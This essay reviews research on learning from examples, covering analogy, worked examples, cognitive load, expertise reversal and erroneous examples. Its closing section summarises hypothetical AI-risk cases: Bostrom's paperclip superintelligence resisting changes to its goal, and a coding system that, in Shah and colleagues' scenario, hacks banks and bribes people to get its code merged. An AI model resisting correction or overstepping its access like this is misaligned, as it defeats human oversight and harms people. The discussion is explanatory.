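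People rarely make these comparisons unless someone asks them to. Among the consultants who described the two cases separately, only 17 percent made any link between them, compared with 88 percent of those asked to compare them. The consultants were experienced professionals, and the cases were on consecutive pages and illustrated the same kind of contract. Textbook writers and teachers who present several good examples can't rely on people to compare them unprompted.

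Asking people to compare cases is sometimes not enough either. When Catrambone and Holyoak told students only to describe how two stories were similar, many wrote about features that had nothing to do with the solution, such as a hero who saves the day. That is a reasonable way to compare stories. Detailed cases have more of these accidental similarities, and many real cases are detailed.

A more basic difficulty is that people who compare two cases keep whatever the cases share, whether or not it matters. Suppose a student compares the slide problem with one about a block on a higher slope. Both use conservation of energy, but both also have a block, a slope and a fall, and the student can't tell from the pair which of these to keep. Comparing the slide problem with the spring problem would rule out the slope and the fall.

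The evidence that pairs of similar cases do this harm is mixed. Catrambone and Holyoak gave some students two military stories, some two firefighting stories, and some one of each, and the combination made no difference to how many solved the radiation problem. But so few solved it before getting a hint that a difference would have been hard to see. In a study of four-year-olds that Alfieri and colleagues describe, children learned a made-up word for a baseball cap and a fedora, which are alike in shape, color, and use. They then applied the word more readily to a sombrero than to an igloo of similar shape and color. The children already knew what hats were for, which probably helped them pick the right similarity. Someone new to a subject lacks that kind of knowledge. A teacher has to know the principle to choose a pair of cases that differ in everything else.

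## When does studying a solution beat solving the problem?

The students who compared the general with the fire chief were reading someone else's solutions. Many teachers would rather have students solve problems themselves. The mathematics educator Van Engen wrote in 1959 that the best way to teach children to solve problems was to give them plenty of problems. According to Atkinson and colleagues, practice was still a favored approach when the psychologist John Sweller and his colleagues began testing it in the early 1980s.

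### Algebra with half the answers filled in

Sweller and Cooper described five experiments in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985). The first compared Year 9, Year 11 and university students. Those with more experience were better at recalling equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different solutions. Experience in algebra, like experience in physics, seems to give people a set of problem types that they can recognize.

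The other four experiments tested whether students could learn those types faster by studying solutions. One group solved a series of problems. The other group got pairs of problems with the same structure, where only the first came with its solution. Sweller and Cooper assumed that students would find the pairs more motivating than reading one solution after another.

Students needed much less time to study an example than to solve a problem. Those who studied examples then solved similar problems faster and made fewer mistakes. According to Andy Matuschak's reading notes on the paper, the fifth experiment controlled for study time, and the examples group took about half as long on similar test problems as the problem-solving group and made about a fifth as many errors.

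The benefit appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples. In a made-up case, a student who had studied the solution to 5(x − 2) = 3x would quickly solve 7(x − 3) = 4x, but might be no better than other students at 12/(x − 1) = 4. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners know the general rules of algebra only through a few schemas for particular types of problem, and may need a lot of practice on a wider range of problems before they can separate the rules from those types.

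Cooper and Sweller followed this up in 1987. They argued that to solve an unfamiliar problem, a student needs schemas and also needs rules practiced until they take little thought, which takes longer. With longer training, the examples group did better on altered problems too. Likourezos and Kalyuga cite the 1987 paper among studies suggesting that worked examples and variety can improve transfer. (They cite the 1985 paper for this as well, though its benefits did not extend to problems with a different structure.)

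### One equation solved two ways

Suppose a beginner knows the rules of algebra but has never met an equation like 5(x − 2) = 3x. The goal is to get x by itself. A common strategy, which psychologists call means-ends analysis, is to compare what you have with what you want and look for a move that removes one of the differences:

1. The 5 is in the way, so divide both sides by 5: x − 2 = 3x/5.
2. The 2 is in the way, so add 2 to both sides: x = 3x/5 + 2.
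3. Now x is alone on the left, but there is another x on the right, so this isn't an answer.
4. Subtract 3x/5 from both sides to get 2x/5 = 2, and then x = 5.

The student does the algebra correctly and gets the right answer. But to do so they have to keep track of the goal, the current equation, the difference they are working on, and the moves they might try next. That is about as much as working memory holds, so they have little room to notice that the trouble came from having x on both sides, which is what they would need to remember for the next equation of this type.

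In physics, beginners often work backwards from the quantity they want. A student who wants the speed of a block looks for a formula with speed in it, finds that it also contains an unknown time, and looks for a formula for the time. They have to remember why they wanted the time while they look for it.

A worked example of the same equation has no search in it:

1. Multiply out the bracket: 5x − 10 = 3x.
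2. Collect the x terms on one side and the numbers on the other: 5x − 3x = 10.
3. Simplify: 2x = 10.
4. Divide by 2: x = 5.

The reader can focus on how each line leads to the next and on which feature of the equation made the second step necessary.

This explanation is part of Sweller's cognitive load theory. The theory separates intrinsic load, which comes from the material itself, from extraneous load, which comes from how a teacher presents the material or what the learner has to do with it. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that extraneous load may use up working memory that a learner needs for intrinsic load. On this view, the search in the first solution is extraneous because the learner needs it to get the answer but not to learn the problem type.

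If that is right, a worked example should lose its advantage when it is hard to read. Tarmizi and Sweller (1988), whose experiments Atkinson and colleagues describe, tested this with circle geometry. Their examples separated the diagram from the explanation, so students had to look back and forth to match them up. One group solved problems, and the other got six pairs of problems with the first of each pair worked out. The examples group did no better on any measure and took longer to solve the test problems. The researchers then wrote the explanation into the diagram, next to the angles and lines it referred to. Students who studied this version learned more than those who solved problems or studied the split examples. Ward and Sweller (1990) found much the same in high school physics classes with homework on optics.

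These experiments are good evidence for the theory because the solution was the same in both formats and only the work of reading it changed. Still, researchers can't observe load directly. They usually ask people to rate their mental effort from 1 to 9, and can't tell from a rating what the effort went into.

Trafton and Reiser (1993), in *The contributions of studying examples and solving problems to skill acquisition*, distinguish two kinds of theory about why examples help. In the first, people form rules while they study an example. In the second, the example only guides them through the next problem, and they form the rules while solving it. Trafton and Reiser favored the second kind, but some later results fit it poorly. Van Gog, Kester and colleagues (2015), in *Testing After Worked Example Study Does Not Enhance Delayed Problem-Solving Performance*, report two earlier studies in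 which people who only read examples did as well on an immediate test as people who got examples paired with problems. The readers had solved nothing during training, so they must have learned something usable from reading.

In the same studies, people who got each problem before its example did worse than either group, although they saw the same pairs. Beginners seem to learn less from a solution if they have just struggled with the problem than if they read the solution first, at least when they are tested soon afterwards.

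### What 55 studies add up to

Many studies have followed up on Sweller and Cooper's result. In *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) screened 8,033 abstracts and kept 43 articles, with 55 studies of mathematics learning from elementary school to college. On average, worked examples improved performance by g = 0.48, which the University of Delaware put at 18 percentile points. Most of the articles were about middle-school students learning algebra or geometry.

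Individual results vary widely around the average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022), a conference poster by the same four researchers, reported an earlier version of the analysis, with 49 studies. The average was 0.43, but the 185 individual results ranged from −1.80 to 4.66, and 41 favored the group without examples. Results from small studies vary by chance, so some would be negative even if examples always helped a little. But the researchers estimated that chance accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation. The rest reflects real differences among the studies in what they taught, whom they taught, how they tested it, or how well they were run. A result of 4.66 is hard to believe of any teaching method, because it would put the average student in the examples group above all but about two in a million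 students in the other group.

So a teacher can't assume that a particular set of examples will produce a gain of half a standard deviation. In the poster, none of the features tested made a reliable difference to the size of the gain. The published version, which used a somewhat different set of studies, found two that did. Correct examples on their own helped more than incorrect ones or a mixture, and examples with self-explanation prompts helped less than those without. It made little difference whether students were learning a skill for the first time or practicing it.

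The quality of the studies also varies. In June 2026 the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that rates education research, reviewed one of the trials in the analysis, *Support for Struggling Students in Algebra* (Barbieri and Booth, 2016). The reviewed finding, on correct worked examples, came from 81 eighth-graders. The trial had lost a large share of its participants, but the remaining groups had been similar enough at the start to compare, so it met the service's standards only "with reservations."

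### Better practice for the other group

A student who gets stuck on a problem and has nobody to ask will learn little, so it isn't surprising that studying a written solution works better. For years, researchers compared examples mostly with this kind of unassisted practice. LearnLab's *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?* describes a stronger alternative, a computer program called a Cognitive Tutor. The program chooses problems based on an estimate of what each student knows, gives hints, and flags incorrect steps.

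In *The worked-example effect: Not an artefact of lousy control conditions* (2009), Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues compared a standard Cognitive Tutor with a version that added worked examples and gradually left more of the steps for students to fill in. Students with the examples needed less time in both experiments. In the first, they ended up with about the same skill and understanding as the others, and in the second, they understood the ideas better.

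Examples seem to help compared with tutored practice too, but in a different way. Students who study examples usually do better on the test than students who practice unassisted. Van Gog and colleagues cite several comparisons with tutored practice, and in all of them they describe the benefit as efficiency, meaning that students did as well or better in less time. Students could use the time saved to study more examples, but those who have a tutor shouldn't expect examples to raise their scores by half a standard deviation.

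Research on memory raises a different objection. People who have read a text usually remember it better later if they test themselves on it than if they read it again. Solving a problem after reading an example is a kind of test, so alternating examples with problems ought to beat examples alone, especially after a delay.

Van Gog and colleagues looked for this benefit in four experiments. In the first, 120 students at a Dutch university learned to find the fault in an electrical circuit. They had four minutes for each of four tasks, and then took a test either five minutes or a week later:

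| What students did | Score after 5 minutes | Score after 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| Studied four examples | 75% | 50% |
| Studied two examples and solved a similar problem after each | 81% | 51% |
| Studied two examples and wrote down what they remembered after each | 73% | 58% |

The differences among the three methods were well within what chance would produce with 20 people in a group. The delay mattered much more. Averaged over the three methods, scores were about a third lower after a week than after five minutes.

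One possible explanation was that students couldn't yet solve the practice problems, so they had little to retrieve. They scored only 35 percent on the first one. In the third experiment, everyone studied four examples before either solving two problems or studying two more examples. Solving the problems took far more effort (5.3 on the nine-point scale, against 2.9) but made no reliable difference a week later. The fourth experiment repeated this with vocational students learning probability. Those who solved problems scored 50 percent, against 38 percent for those who kept studying, but with 57 students this difference could also be due to chance.

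When van Gog and colleagues combined all their comparisons, the people who solved problems came out 5.8 percentage points ahead, with a range of uncertainty from −0.6 to 12.3. They describe this as no evidence of a benefit, and their title says that testing does not enhance performance. The title goes too far, because the best single estimate is a small benefit from solving problems, and the data can't rule out a benefit of 12 points, which many teachers would welcome.

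According to Matuschak's notes on the worked example effect, the memory researcher Jeffrey Karpicke objects that these experiments used retrieval practice badly. Van Gog and colleagues gave no feedback on the practice problems, and they suggest trying it. But everyone in their experiments began with an example, so even if testing proved clearly better, that would support adding practice after studying a solution and wouldn't show that beginners should start without one.

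Practice problems may also help students judge how much they have learned. Van Gog and colleagues describe an experiment by Baars and others in which students who solved a problem after each example learned no more than students who only studied the examples, but were less likely to overestimate how well they would do on the test. Readers can mistake the ease of following a written solution for the ability to produce it.

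### Students who explain the steps to themselves

Two people can read the same solution and learn different amounts from it. In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues asked college students who had read the earlier chapters of a physics textbook to talk aloud while they studied examples from it. The students then solved problems on the same material, and the researchers compared what the more successful ("Good") and less successful ("Poor") students had said about the examples.

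The Good students had said more. According to the abstract of *Self-explanations*, they worked out the conditions for the actions in a solution. In the third step of the slide problem, the block loses no energy on the way down. A reader who explains this might say, "That's because there's no friction, so I couldn't do this on a rough slope," while one who doesn't might say, "OK, so v² is 98." The first reader has added a condition for using the method again. The novices in the 1981 study mostly left out such conditions when they talked about conservation of energy. The Poor students explained less to themselves and later relied more on looking back at the examples.

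Matuschak notes that there were only eight students. The researchers also sorted them by how well they solved problems, so perhaps the better physicists had more to say. Bielaczyc, Pirolli and Brown (1995) tested whether the explaining caused the success. They took 24 university students who had never programmed and trained some of them to use the strategies that successful students had used in earlier studies. The trained students then solved programming problems better than the others. That supports a causal link, but the training also covered how to monitor and manage their own studying, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed.

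Few teachers have time for training like that. It's much easier to print a question beside the example. For the ballot-box problem, the question might be "Why did they multiply the two probabilities?", a prompt that Rebecca Adler, a doctoral student in psychology, gives in an article about the 2023 meta-analysis. Barbieri and colleagues found that the advantage of examples over problem solving was smaller in studies that used prompts. They describe this as "a negative effect in comparison to" examples without prompts, which doesn't mean that students with prompts did worse than students who only solved problems.

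Most of that comparison is between different sets of studies, which may have differed in other ways. If researchers tend to add prompts to incorrect examples, which helped less anyway, the two findings could partly be the same finding. Prompts also take time that students could spend on more examples.

According to Learning & the Brain's *Using "Worked Examples" in Mathematics Instruction*, the researchers suggest that students often wrote poor explanations, some of which may have repeated their existing misconceptions. A student who answers that you multiply probabilities "because there are two of them" is practicing a mistaken idea. The article mentions a study in which students with little background knowledge wrote weak explanations of what causes earthquakes and learned less as a result.

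An earlier meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues (2018) looked directly at the effect of asking for explanations, across many subjects. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) breaks down the results. Prompts improved learning by 0.79 when students were reading a text and 0.48 when they were solving problems, but by only 0.36 when they were studying worked examples, and the last figure is not statistically reliable. The kind of prompt also mattered. Asking students to put a concept into their own terms was worth about 0.87, while asking them to justify a step was worth 0.42. So prompts are probably of little average use with worked examples, though a good one may be worth including. (With examples that contain errors, *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) found that prompts or ready-made explanations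 did help.)

This is consistent with the 1989 study, in which the best students came up with useful explanations unprompted. A printed question can get every student to write something, but it doesn't teach them the physics they need to answer it well.

### Examples that help less as people learn

If worked examples help by sparing people a search, they shouldn't help people who don't need to search. Someone who has the energy schema can solve the slide problem almost as fast as they can read it. For them, the four steps are just something to check against what they would have done anyway.

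Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues, in *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples* (2001), tested this with apprentices in mechanical trades. Inexperienced apprentices who studied worked examples did better on later tests than similar apprentices who solved problems, and rated the mental load as lower. As the apprentices gained experience, the examples became redundant, and eventually those who solved problems did better. This is called the expertise reversal effect. "Expertise" here means knowledge of a particular kind of task, so an apprentice may need examples for one machine but not for another. The Chartered College of Teaching points out that the term does not mean professional expertise.

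Many other studies have found a similar pattern. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarizes a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025), which combined 176 results from 60 studies with nearly 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with more prior knowledge did better with less support, by 0.428. Support included other kinds of help besides worked examples. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

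These figures suggest that giving a whole class solutions to study could help half of it and hold back the other half. But "little" and "more" are relative, and no test score marks the point where a learner should switch to solving problems. The evidence from mathematics is more mixed. According to Adler, some of the studies that Barbieri and colleagues reviewed found that examples helped students who knew less the most, others found that they helped students who knew more the most, and others found no difference. Perhaps few of the students in those studies knew enough for the examples to hinder them, since someone halfway through an algebra course is still a beginner at most of it.

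Teachers can remove the help gradually instead of choosing one method for everybody. After reading the full solution to 5(x − 2) = 3x, a student might get 7(x − 3) = 4x with the lines 7x − 21 = 4x and 3x = 21 filled in, and only have to finish. The next equation would have one line filled in, and the one after that none. Schwonke and colleagues built this method, called fading, into their version of the tutor. A student who can't supply the missing line needs another full example. Van Gog and colleagues noted, though, that as of 2015 nobody had systematically tested whether fading beats ordinary examples after a delay of days or weeks.

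### Who designed this chair?

Problems about equations and circuits have right answers and reliable ways of reaching them. Arianne Rourke wanted to use worked examples in design history, which lacks such methods. In *Cognitive Load Theory, Visual Literacy and Teaching Design History*, she suggests that well-designed examples would help beginners learn to recognize designers' styles. She cites earlier advice that teachers shouldn't expect students to discover accurate ideas about an artwork without direction.

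Rourke and Sweller (2009) tested the idea in *The Worked-Example Effect Using Ill-Defined Problems*. University students learned to recognize the work of particular designers, either by studying worked examples or by attempting the equivalent problems. A hypothetical worked example is a picture of a chair with notes on the features that suggest who designed it, such as the bent steel tubing or the shape of the arms. The students who studied examples became better at recognizing designers' work than those who attempted the problems.

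This study extends the worked-example effect to a task where no formula leads to the answer. Students have to identify a chair's designer by weighing several features at once, and two chairs by the same designer may share only some of them. But there is still a correct answer, which historians usually know, so the study provides little evidence about questions on which well-informed people reach different conclusions.

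Law comes closer. In *The worked example and expertise reversal effect in less structured tasks* (2013), Nievelstein and others tested whether law students learn to reason about cases better by studying worked examples or by trying the cases themselves. They expected that examples might stay useful for longer than in mathematics, because less structured tasks take longer to master. Examples helped both the novices and the more advanced students, with no reversal, perhaps because a third-year student can know a lot of law and still be a beginner at putting an argument together. This result agrees with the weaker reversal that Tetzlaff and colleagues found in languages and the humanities.

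Renkl lists similar attempts in essay writing about English literature, mathematical proof, chemistry experiments and scientific argument. In each, someone has to decide what counts as a good answer before anyone can say that one group learned more. Two law professors who would decide a case differently can often still agree that a student found the right statute, applied it to the facts, and dealt with the obvious counterargument, so they can score the reasoning without agreeing on the verdict. But if they disagree about which statute applies, they'll write different worked examples, and each professor's students will score well on that professor's test.

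## When does an example mislead?

An example can mislead people who remember and use it, by keeping them from other ideas or leading them to a wrong one. Gick and Holyoak's 1980 experiments with the general and the doctor showed signs of both problems alongside the benefits. People who read a useful example but never think of it are no worse off than if they hadn't read it.

### Fewer other ideas

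In the second of those experiments, Gick and Holyoak asked students to write down every solution they thought of, including ones they went on to reject. Besides converging rays, students suggested making the healthy tissue less sensitive to the rays or protecting it in some way. Students who had read a story rarely did so:

| What students read | Proposed converging rays | Proposed protecting the tissue | All proposals except converging rays, per person |
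|---|---|---|---|
| The general attacks the fortress | 76% | 2% | 1.17 |
| The general holds a parade | 49% | 16% | 1.40 |
| No story | 8% | 28% | 2.12 |

The first experiment showed signs of the same thing. Three of the ten people who read no story suggested treating or shielding the tissue, but none of the ten who read about the attack did. One of those ten, the man who remembered an advertisement about light bulbs, said he liked his first solution so much that he had trouble thinking of others.

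The last column overstates the loss because it leaves out the converging-rays solution. If we count that solution once for each student who gave it, students who read the attack story made about 1.9 proposals each, compared with 2.2 for students who read no story. So the story mostly changed which ideas students proposed, and only slightly reduced how many.

Giving up the other ideas may also have been sensible. Converging rays meet every condition in the problem, while a lead shield would be hard to place inside a patient's stomach. In the first experiment, seven people who had read about the attack proposed converging rays and at least one other solution, and they rated converging rays as far more practical (1.43 against 4.64, where lower is better). Another version of the story, in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines, fits the medical problem badly. People who read it proposed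 more alternatives than any other group, an average of 2.70 each. This suggests that people keep looking for solutions until they have a good one, even if a story has already given them a poor one.

But the students had instructions to list everything, so they weren't supposed to stop at a good answer. We can't tell whether they had trouble thinking of other solutions or just didn't bother. One way to find out would be to tell them that converging rays won't work for this patient, and see whether they then do as well as students who never read the story. If they do, the story has only saved them time. If they don't, it has cost them something that would matter whenever the first answer turns out to be wrong. (Protecting the tissue isn't a silly idea either. Real doctors sometimes give drugs that change how sensitive a tumor is to radiation, which comes from the same line of thought.)

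### Soldiers can wait, but rays can't

The tunnel story also led people to a bad solution. Eight of the ten who read it suggested operating on the patient to open a path for the rays, although the problem says an operation is impossible. A few pointed out that the problem might only rule out operating to remove the tumor, but most of those who suggested an operation thought the idea was dubious.

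The third experiment shows more precisely how this happens. Gick and Holyoak gave 45 students the general's problem without its solution and asked what he should do. Twenty-four suggested sending small groups down a single road, one after another, which could work because the first groups can wait near the fortress until the rest arrive. The students then tried the radiation problem, with a hint to use the first one. Ten of the 24 (42 percent) suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21 (14 percent).

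Spreading out the rays can't work in this puzzle. Weak rays have no effect on the tumor, and today's ray doesn't wait beside the tumor for tomorrow's. Strong rays harm the tumor and the healthy tissue equally, however long the doctor leaves between doses. (In real radiotherapy, doctors do spread treatment over many sessions, partly because healthy tissue can recover in between. Nothing in the puzzle says that it recovers better than the tumor does.)

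Of the 22 students who had the better idea of sending the general's troops down different roads, nine (41 percent) went on to propose converging rays. So students carried over the workable approach at nearly the same rate as the unworkable one. They were evidently good at mapping their own solution onto the new problem, but not at noticing when a difference between soldiers and rays made it useless.

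This evidence is limited because the students chose their own solutions to the general's problem, so people who like to do things in stages may simply have done so for both problems. Some may also have written down the idea of spreading out the rays while knowing that it wouldn't work. Gick and Holyoak say only that a false analogy may make people worse at judging a solution.

A wrong idea can also be a step toward the right one. In the first experiment, a student who had read about the attack tried to relate it to the patient and came up with repeated weak doses. The student then noticed that weak rays don't affect the tumor, and was stuck. When the experimenter suggested going back to the story, the student kept the weak rays but had them arrive from many directions at once. Checking the idea against the problem, which Gentner calls the evaluation stage of analogy, helped the student correct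 it.

### Plumbing and the heart

Analogies used in teaching can do lasting damage, unlike a false analogy in a half-hour experiment. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) describes mistakes that medical students still made after taking courses on the subject. Many of these mistakes came from analogies, including good ones that teachers had chosen for sound reasons.

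Teachers often compare blood circulation to household plumbing. The comparison works well for resistance, since it is harder to push fluid through a narrow vessel or pipe. But pipes are rigid and tap pressure is steady, while blood vessels stretch and the heart pumps in beats. The stretchiness of the vessels and the effort of getting the blood moving again with every beat therefore also oppose its flow.

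The students knew that blood vessels stretch, but they mistakenly explained the effect of stretching as a change in the vessel's width. This treats stretching as a change in resistance, the only factor in the plumbing example. They also ignored the density of blood, which affects how hard it is to accelerate, or confused it with its thickness, which affects resistance. A teacher who asked only whether blood vessels are rigid would not have found these mistakes, because the students would have answered correctly.

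Their mistake about heart failure was more serious. In the laboratory, a single muscle fiber pulls harder as someone stretches it, up to a point, and then pulls less. The whole heart pumps more as it fills with more blood, and then levels off. Graphs of the two start out alike, so the students assumed that the heart's graph must also fall at the end. They concluded that a failing heart is like a balloon that has gone baggy from stretching too far, and some physicians and textbooks said much the same. According to Spiro and colleagues, limits in the body keep the heart's fibers from ever stretching that far. They explain that the heart fails because of problems in the processes that activate the muscle, and gets bigger in response, so the students had reversed cause and effect.

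The explanation was easy to believe because the graphs look alike, both involve muscle, failing hearts really are enlarged, and it reuses something the students had already learned. Spiro and colleagues suggest that each resemblance made the others more convincing. To a student, they feel like separate pieces of evidence, but none of them shows whether the fibers in a working heart can stretch far enough to lose their strength, which the analogy depends on.

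Spiro and colleagues give no figures in this paper for how often this happens, and they gathered the examples from open-ended discussions with students that were mostly about other things. They also had no comparison group that learned about the circulation without the plumbing analogy, and some students might have simplified these hard topics in the same way whatever their teachers said. The mistake about heart failure is especially weak evidence against teachers' analogies, because students often came up with that comparison themselves.

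Spiro and colleagues also say that the mistakes persisted even when teachers and textbooks explained where an analogy fails. Over time, students forgot the warning but remembered the analogy. Gray and Holyoak (2021) are less worried about imperfect analogies. They discuss a lesson that compares a cell to a restaurant kitchen, and point out that kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two. They think such an analogy can still be valuable if the instructor recognizes its shortcomings, because it draws attention to the most important relations, and a perfect analogy is often impossible to find.

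The disagreement is partly about which students each side has in mind. Someone who takes one biology course and remembers the cell as a sort of kitchen loses very little, but a future doctor who remembers a failing heart as a baggy balloon may misunderstand a patient's illness. Spiro and colleagues accept that simple analogies help beginners and that too much complexity too early can confuse them. They argue that the early simplification can interfere with later learning, so teachers have more reason to worry about it when their students will go further in the subject.

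### Correcting one analogy with another

If a warning is too weak to compete with a vivid image, a second vivid image might do better. Spiro and colleagues show how this could work for muscle. A muscle contracts because tiny arms on one set of filaments grab the filaments next to them, pull, let go and grab again further along. Teachers often compare this to a rowing crew. Spiro and colleagues list what that comparison gets right and wrong, then choose another to fix some of what is wrong, and so on:

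| Analogy | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A rowing crew | Many small arms, each moving back and forth against resistance | Rowers pull in unison, oars can tangle, and the boat moves in one direction |
| Two crews in one boat, facing each other | The pull is toward the middle | Oars slip through water, but the arms in a muscle attach to something |
| A turnbuckle, which draws two rods together as it turns | Attached parts move toward the middle, and there is a limit to how short it gets | It has no separate arms, and says little about how far a muscle can lengthen |
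| A woven finger trap | It gets thinner as it stretches, and can stretch only so far | Nothing in it produces force |
| A galley where someone calls out which rowers should pull | Only some of the arms work on any stroke | It leaves out how the arms get their energy |

Students keep each analogy when they learn the next one, except where two crews of rowers replace one. They still use the rowers to think about the arms, and use the finger trap to think about how far a muscle can stretch. To make this manageable, Spiro and colleagues suggest combining the analogies in one picture, on a screen or in the mind, where the parts that matter for the current question stand out and the others fade.

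This is nearly the opposite of comparing the general with the fire chief, where students kept what the two stories had in common. Comparison makes sense when each case contains the whole principle, as those stories did. A rowing crew and a finger trap have almost nothing in common, and a student who kept only that would learn nothing about muscle. A set like this makes sense when each case contains a different piece of the principle.

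When Spiro and colleagues wrote the paper, they had not finished any formal experiments on whether their combined picture works, and relied on informal experience of using it. Five analogies are a lot to hold in mind, even if the teacher introduces them one at a time. The most useful experiment would compare students taught this way with students given the same corrections over the same amount of time, but in plain words next to a labeled diagram of a muscle. The second group might do just as well without the analogies.

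### Examples with a mistake in them

A teacher can also put the mistake in the example on purpose. An erroneous example is a worked example in which at least one step is wrong. Here is one for the earlier equation, 5(x − 2) = 3x:

1. Multiply out the bracket: 5x − 2 = 3x.
2. Collect the x terms: 2x = 2.
3. Divide by 2: x = 1.

The first step is wrong because the 5 should multiply the 2 as well. Putting x = 1 into the original equation gives −5 on one side and 3 on the other. Teachers who use such examples hope students will learn what not to do and why, and will be less likely to make the same mistake.

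Erroneous examples help a little on average. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research*, published in November 2025, combined 177 results from 42 papers and found a benefit of g = 0.136. That would put the average student who studied erroneous examples above about 55 percent of the comparison group. The result is statistically reliable, but the researchers call it weak.

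It also mixes two comparisons, because some students in the other groups studied correct examples and others solved problems. Correct examples usually beat unassisted problem solving, at least for beginners, so erroneous examples could easily look better against problem solving than against correct examples. Suppose, for illustration, that half the results came from each comparison, and that erroneous examples beat problem solving by 0.27 and tied with correct examples. The average would be about 0.14, even though a teacher would gain nothing by choosing erroneous examples over correct ones.

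This may be roughly true in mathematics. In the 2023 meta-analysis by Barbieri and colleagues, correct examples alone did better than incorrect ones or a mixture, although that comparison was indirect. *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning* reports an experiment in which undergraduates practiced fractions with a computer tutor, and some also had to correct errors. Both groups improved by about the same amount.

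Erroneous examples were more useful in the 2025 meta-analysis when students explained the error or were given an explanation of it, whereas worked examples in the 2023 meta-analysis helped less when they came with prompts. A plausible reason is that explanation matters more when the solution is wrong, because a student who copies it without understanding it learns a method that doesn't work, while one who copies a correct solution still has a method that does. The 2025 result also covers ready-made explanations, which don't depend on students thinking of a good one.

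### A trial in five algebra classes

Barbieri and Booth's 2016 trial tested incorrect examples in a classroom, though a single trial can settle little. Over two to seven weeks, students in five Algebra 1 classes did four worksheets on systems of equations with two unknowns. The researchers randomly assigned 46 students to worksheets with four incorrect solutions by imaginary students and four problems to solve. These worksheets highlighted the key mistakes and asked what the imaginary student should have done. Another 47 students got eight problems to solve, and a third group got correct examples.

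The What Works Clearinghouse reviewed the trial and had reservations about the comparison for correct examples. It gave the comparison between incorrect examples and ordinary practice its highest grade for design, because few students had dropped out. These grades reflect how far we can trust a comparison, so a trial can get the highest grade without finding any benefit.

This trial found no reliable difference on the algebra test. Students given only problems averaged 50.34. For students who studied incorrect examples, the review lists an average of 55.27 in one entry and 48.30 in another, without explaining the discrepancy, so it is unclear from the review which group did better. The review also reports results only for all students together, which could hide a benefit for the students who struggle with algebra, the focus of the trial.

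*Evoking Learning by Examples through Reducing Misconceptions and Highlighting Procedures* (Barbieri and Silla, 2023) compared three kinds of worked examples with problem solving in algebra. A reduction in misconceptions accounted for the advantage of all three on a test of algebra concepts. Incorrect examples also led students to explain procedures more in terms of principles, which accounted for these students' advantage in solving problems over those who studied the other examples. This evidence about how examples may help is weaker than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers could assign the examples but not how much each student's misconceptions decreased.

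### What a learner has to know to learn from a mistake

Researchers don't agree on who benefits most from erroneous examples. In an interview with Education Week (2023), Booth said that struggling students tend to benefit from studying both correct and incorrect examples, perhaps more than other students. University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Wrong answers, right learning*, which summarizes a 2025 review of 40 studies by Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer, advises teachers to avoid overwhelming novices and to consider adding more error analysis as students gain expertise. *Targeting fraction misconceptions and reducing high confidence errors in an online tutor* says that incorrect examples may especially help students who know little, but that past results are inconclusive.

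Part of the disagreement may be about what it means to know little. Three students might be shown a worked example that wrongly expands 5(x − 2) = 3x as 5x − 2 = 3x. The first has never multiplied out a bracket, so the line looks like any other to her, and she may remember it as the correct method. The second often makes this mistake himself but can follow every line, so if someone shows him why the 5 has to multiply both terms, he has a good chance of correcting the habit. The third never makes the mistake and has little to learn from it. The second student would probably score low on an algebra test and count as struggling, but he isn't a novice in the way the first is.

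So a learner needs to know enough to follow the steps, and enough about the principle to understand why one of them breaks it. They don't need to be able to find the mistake themselves, since that requires the knowledge the example is supposed to teach. Booth says that some people have asked students to judge whether a solution is right, and that this doesn't work. In her approach, the example is clearly marked as wrong, and students explain what the imaginary student failed to notice.

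The label "wrong" probably isn't enough either, judging by the students who thought of the heart as a balloon. They also needed to know what does make a heart fail, just as the algebra student needs to see 5x − 10 = 3x. Someone who learns only that an idea is mistaken has nothing to replace it with, and may go back to it.

A teacher can mark the error in a worked example only if they know which step was wrong. That is easy to check in algebra. In a report on a runaway train, the bad outcome is obvious, but the mistake could have been the speed, the brakes, the crew's training or the decision to build the line there. A writer who marks one of these as the error is making a judgment that other investigators might dispute. If the writer marks none, readers have to find the mistake themselves, and beginners are the least able to do that.

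## What kind of example is a stock case of AI risk?

Most stock cases of AI risk describe something going wrong, so they are more like the report on the runaway train than the solved equation. Some are fiction, some are experiments that researchers set up to produce a failure, and some are unplanned failures. Six well-known cases from 2003 to 2026 include all three kinds.

### Paperclips, a boat and a coin

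*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses paperclips to make two points. The first is that a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best human minds in practically every field, need not have any goal a person would have. Its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. The second is that a well-meaning team of programmers could make a big mistake in designing a machine's goals, and the machine could then turn the earth, and later growing parts of space, into paperclip factories.

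Bostrom doesn't say what the mistake was. His remedy is to give the machine a friendly top goal, arguing that a machine with that goal will also act to keep it. He leaves open what friendliness would mean and how anyone would program it.

Later writers have filled in more of the story. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) imagine a software-writing system that its developers train on the judgments of human programmers. The system ends up with the goal of getting people to click "merge," the button that accepts a change to a program, and it eventually hacks into banks and uses the money for bribes. Shah, Varma and colleagues call the story quite implausible, but a reader can at least see where the goal came from.

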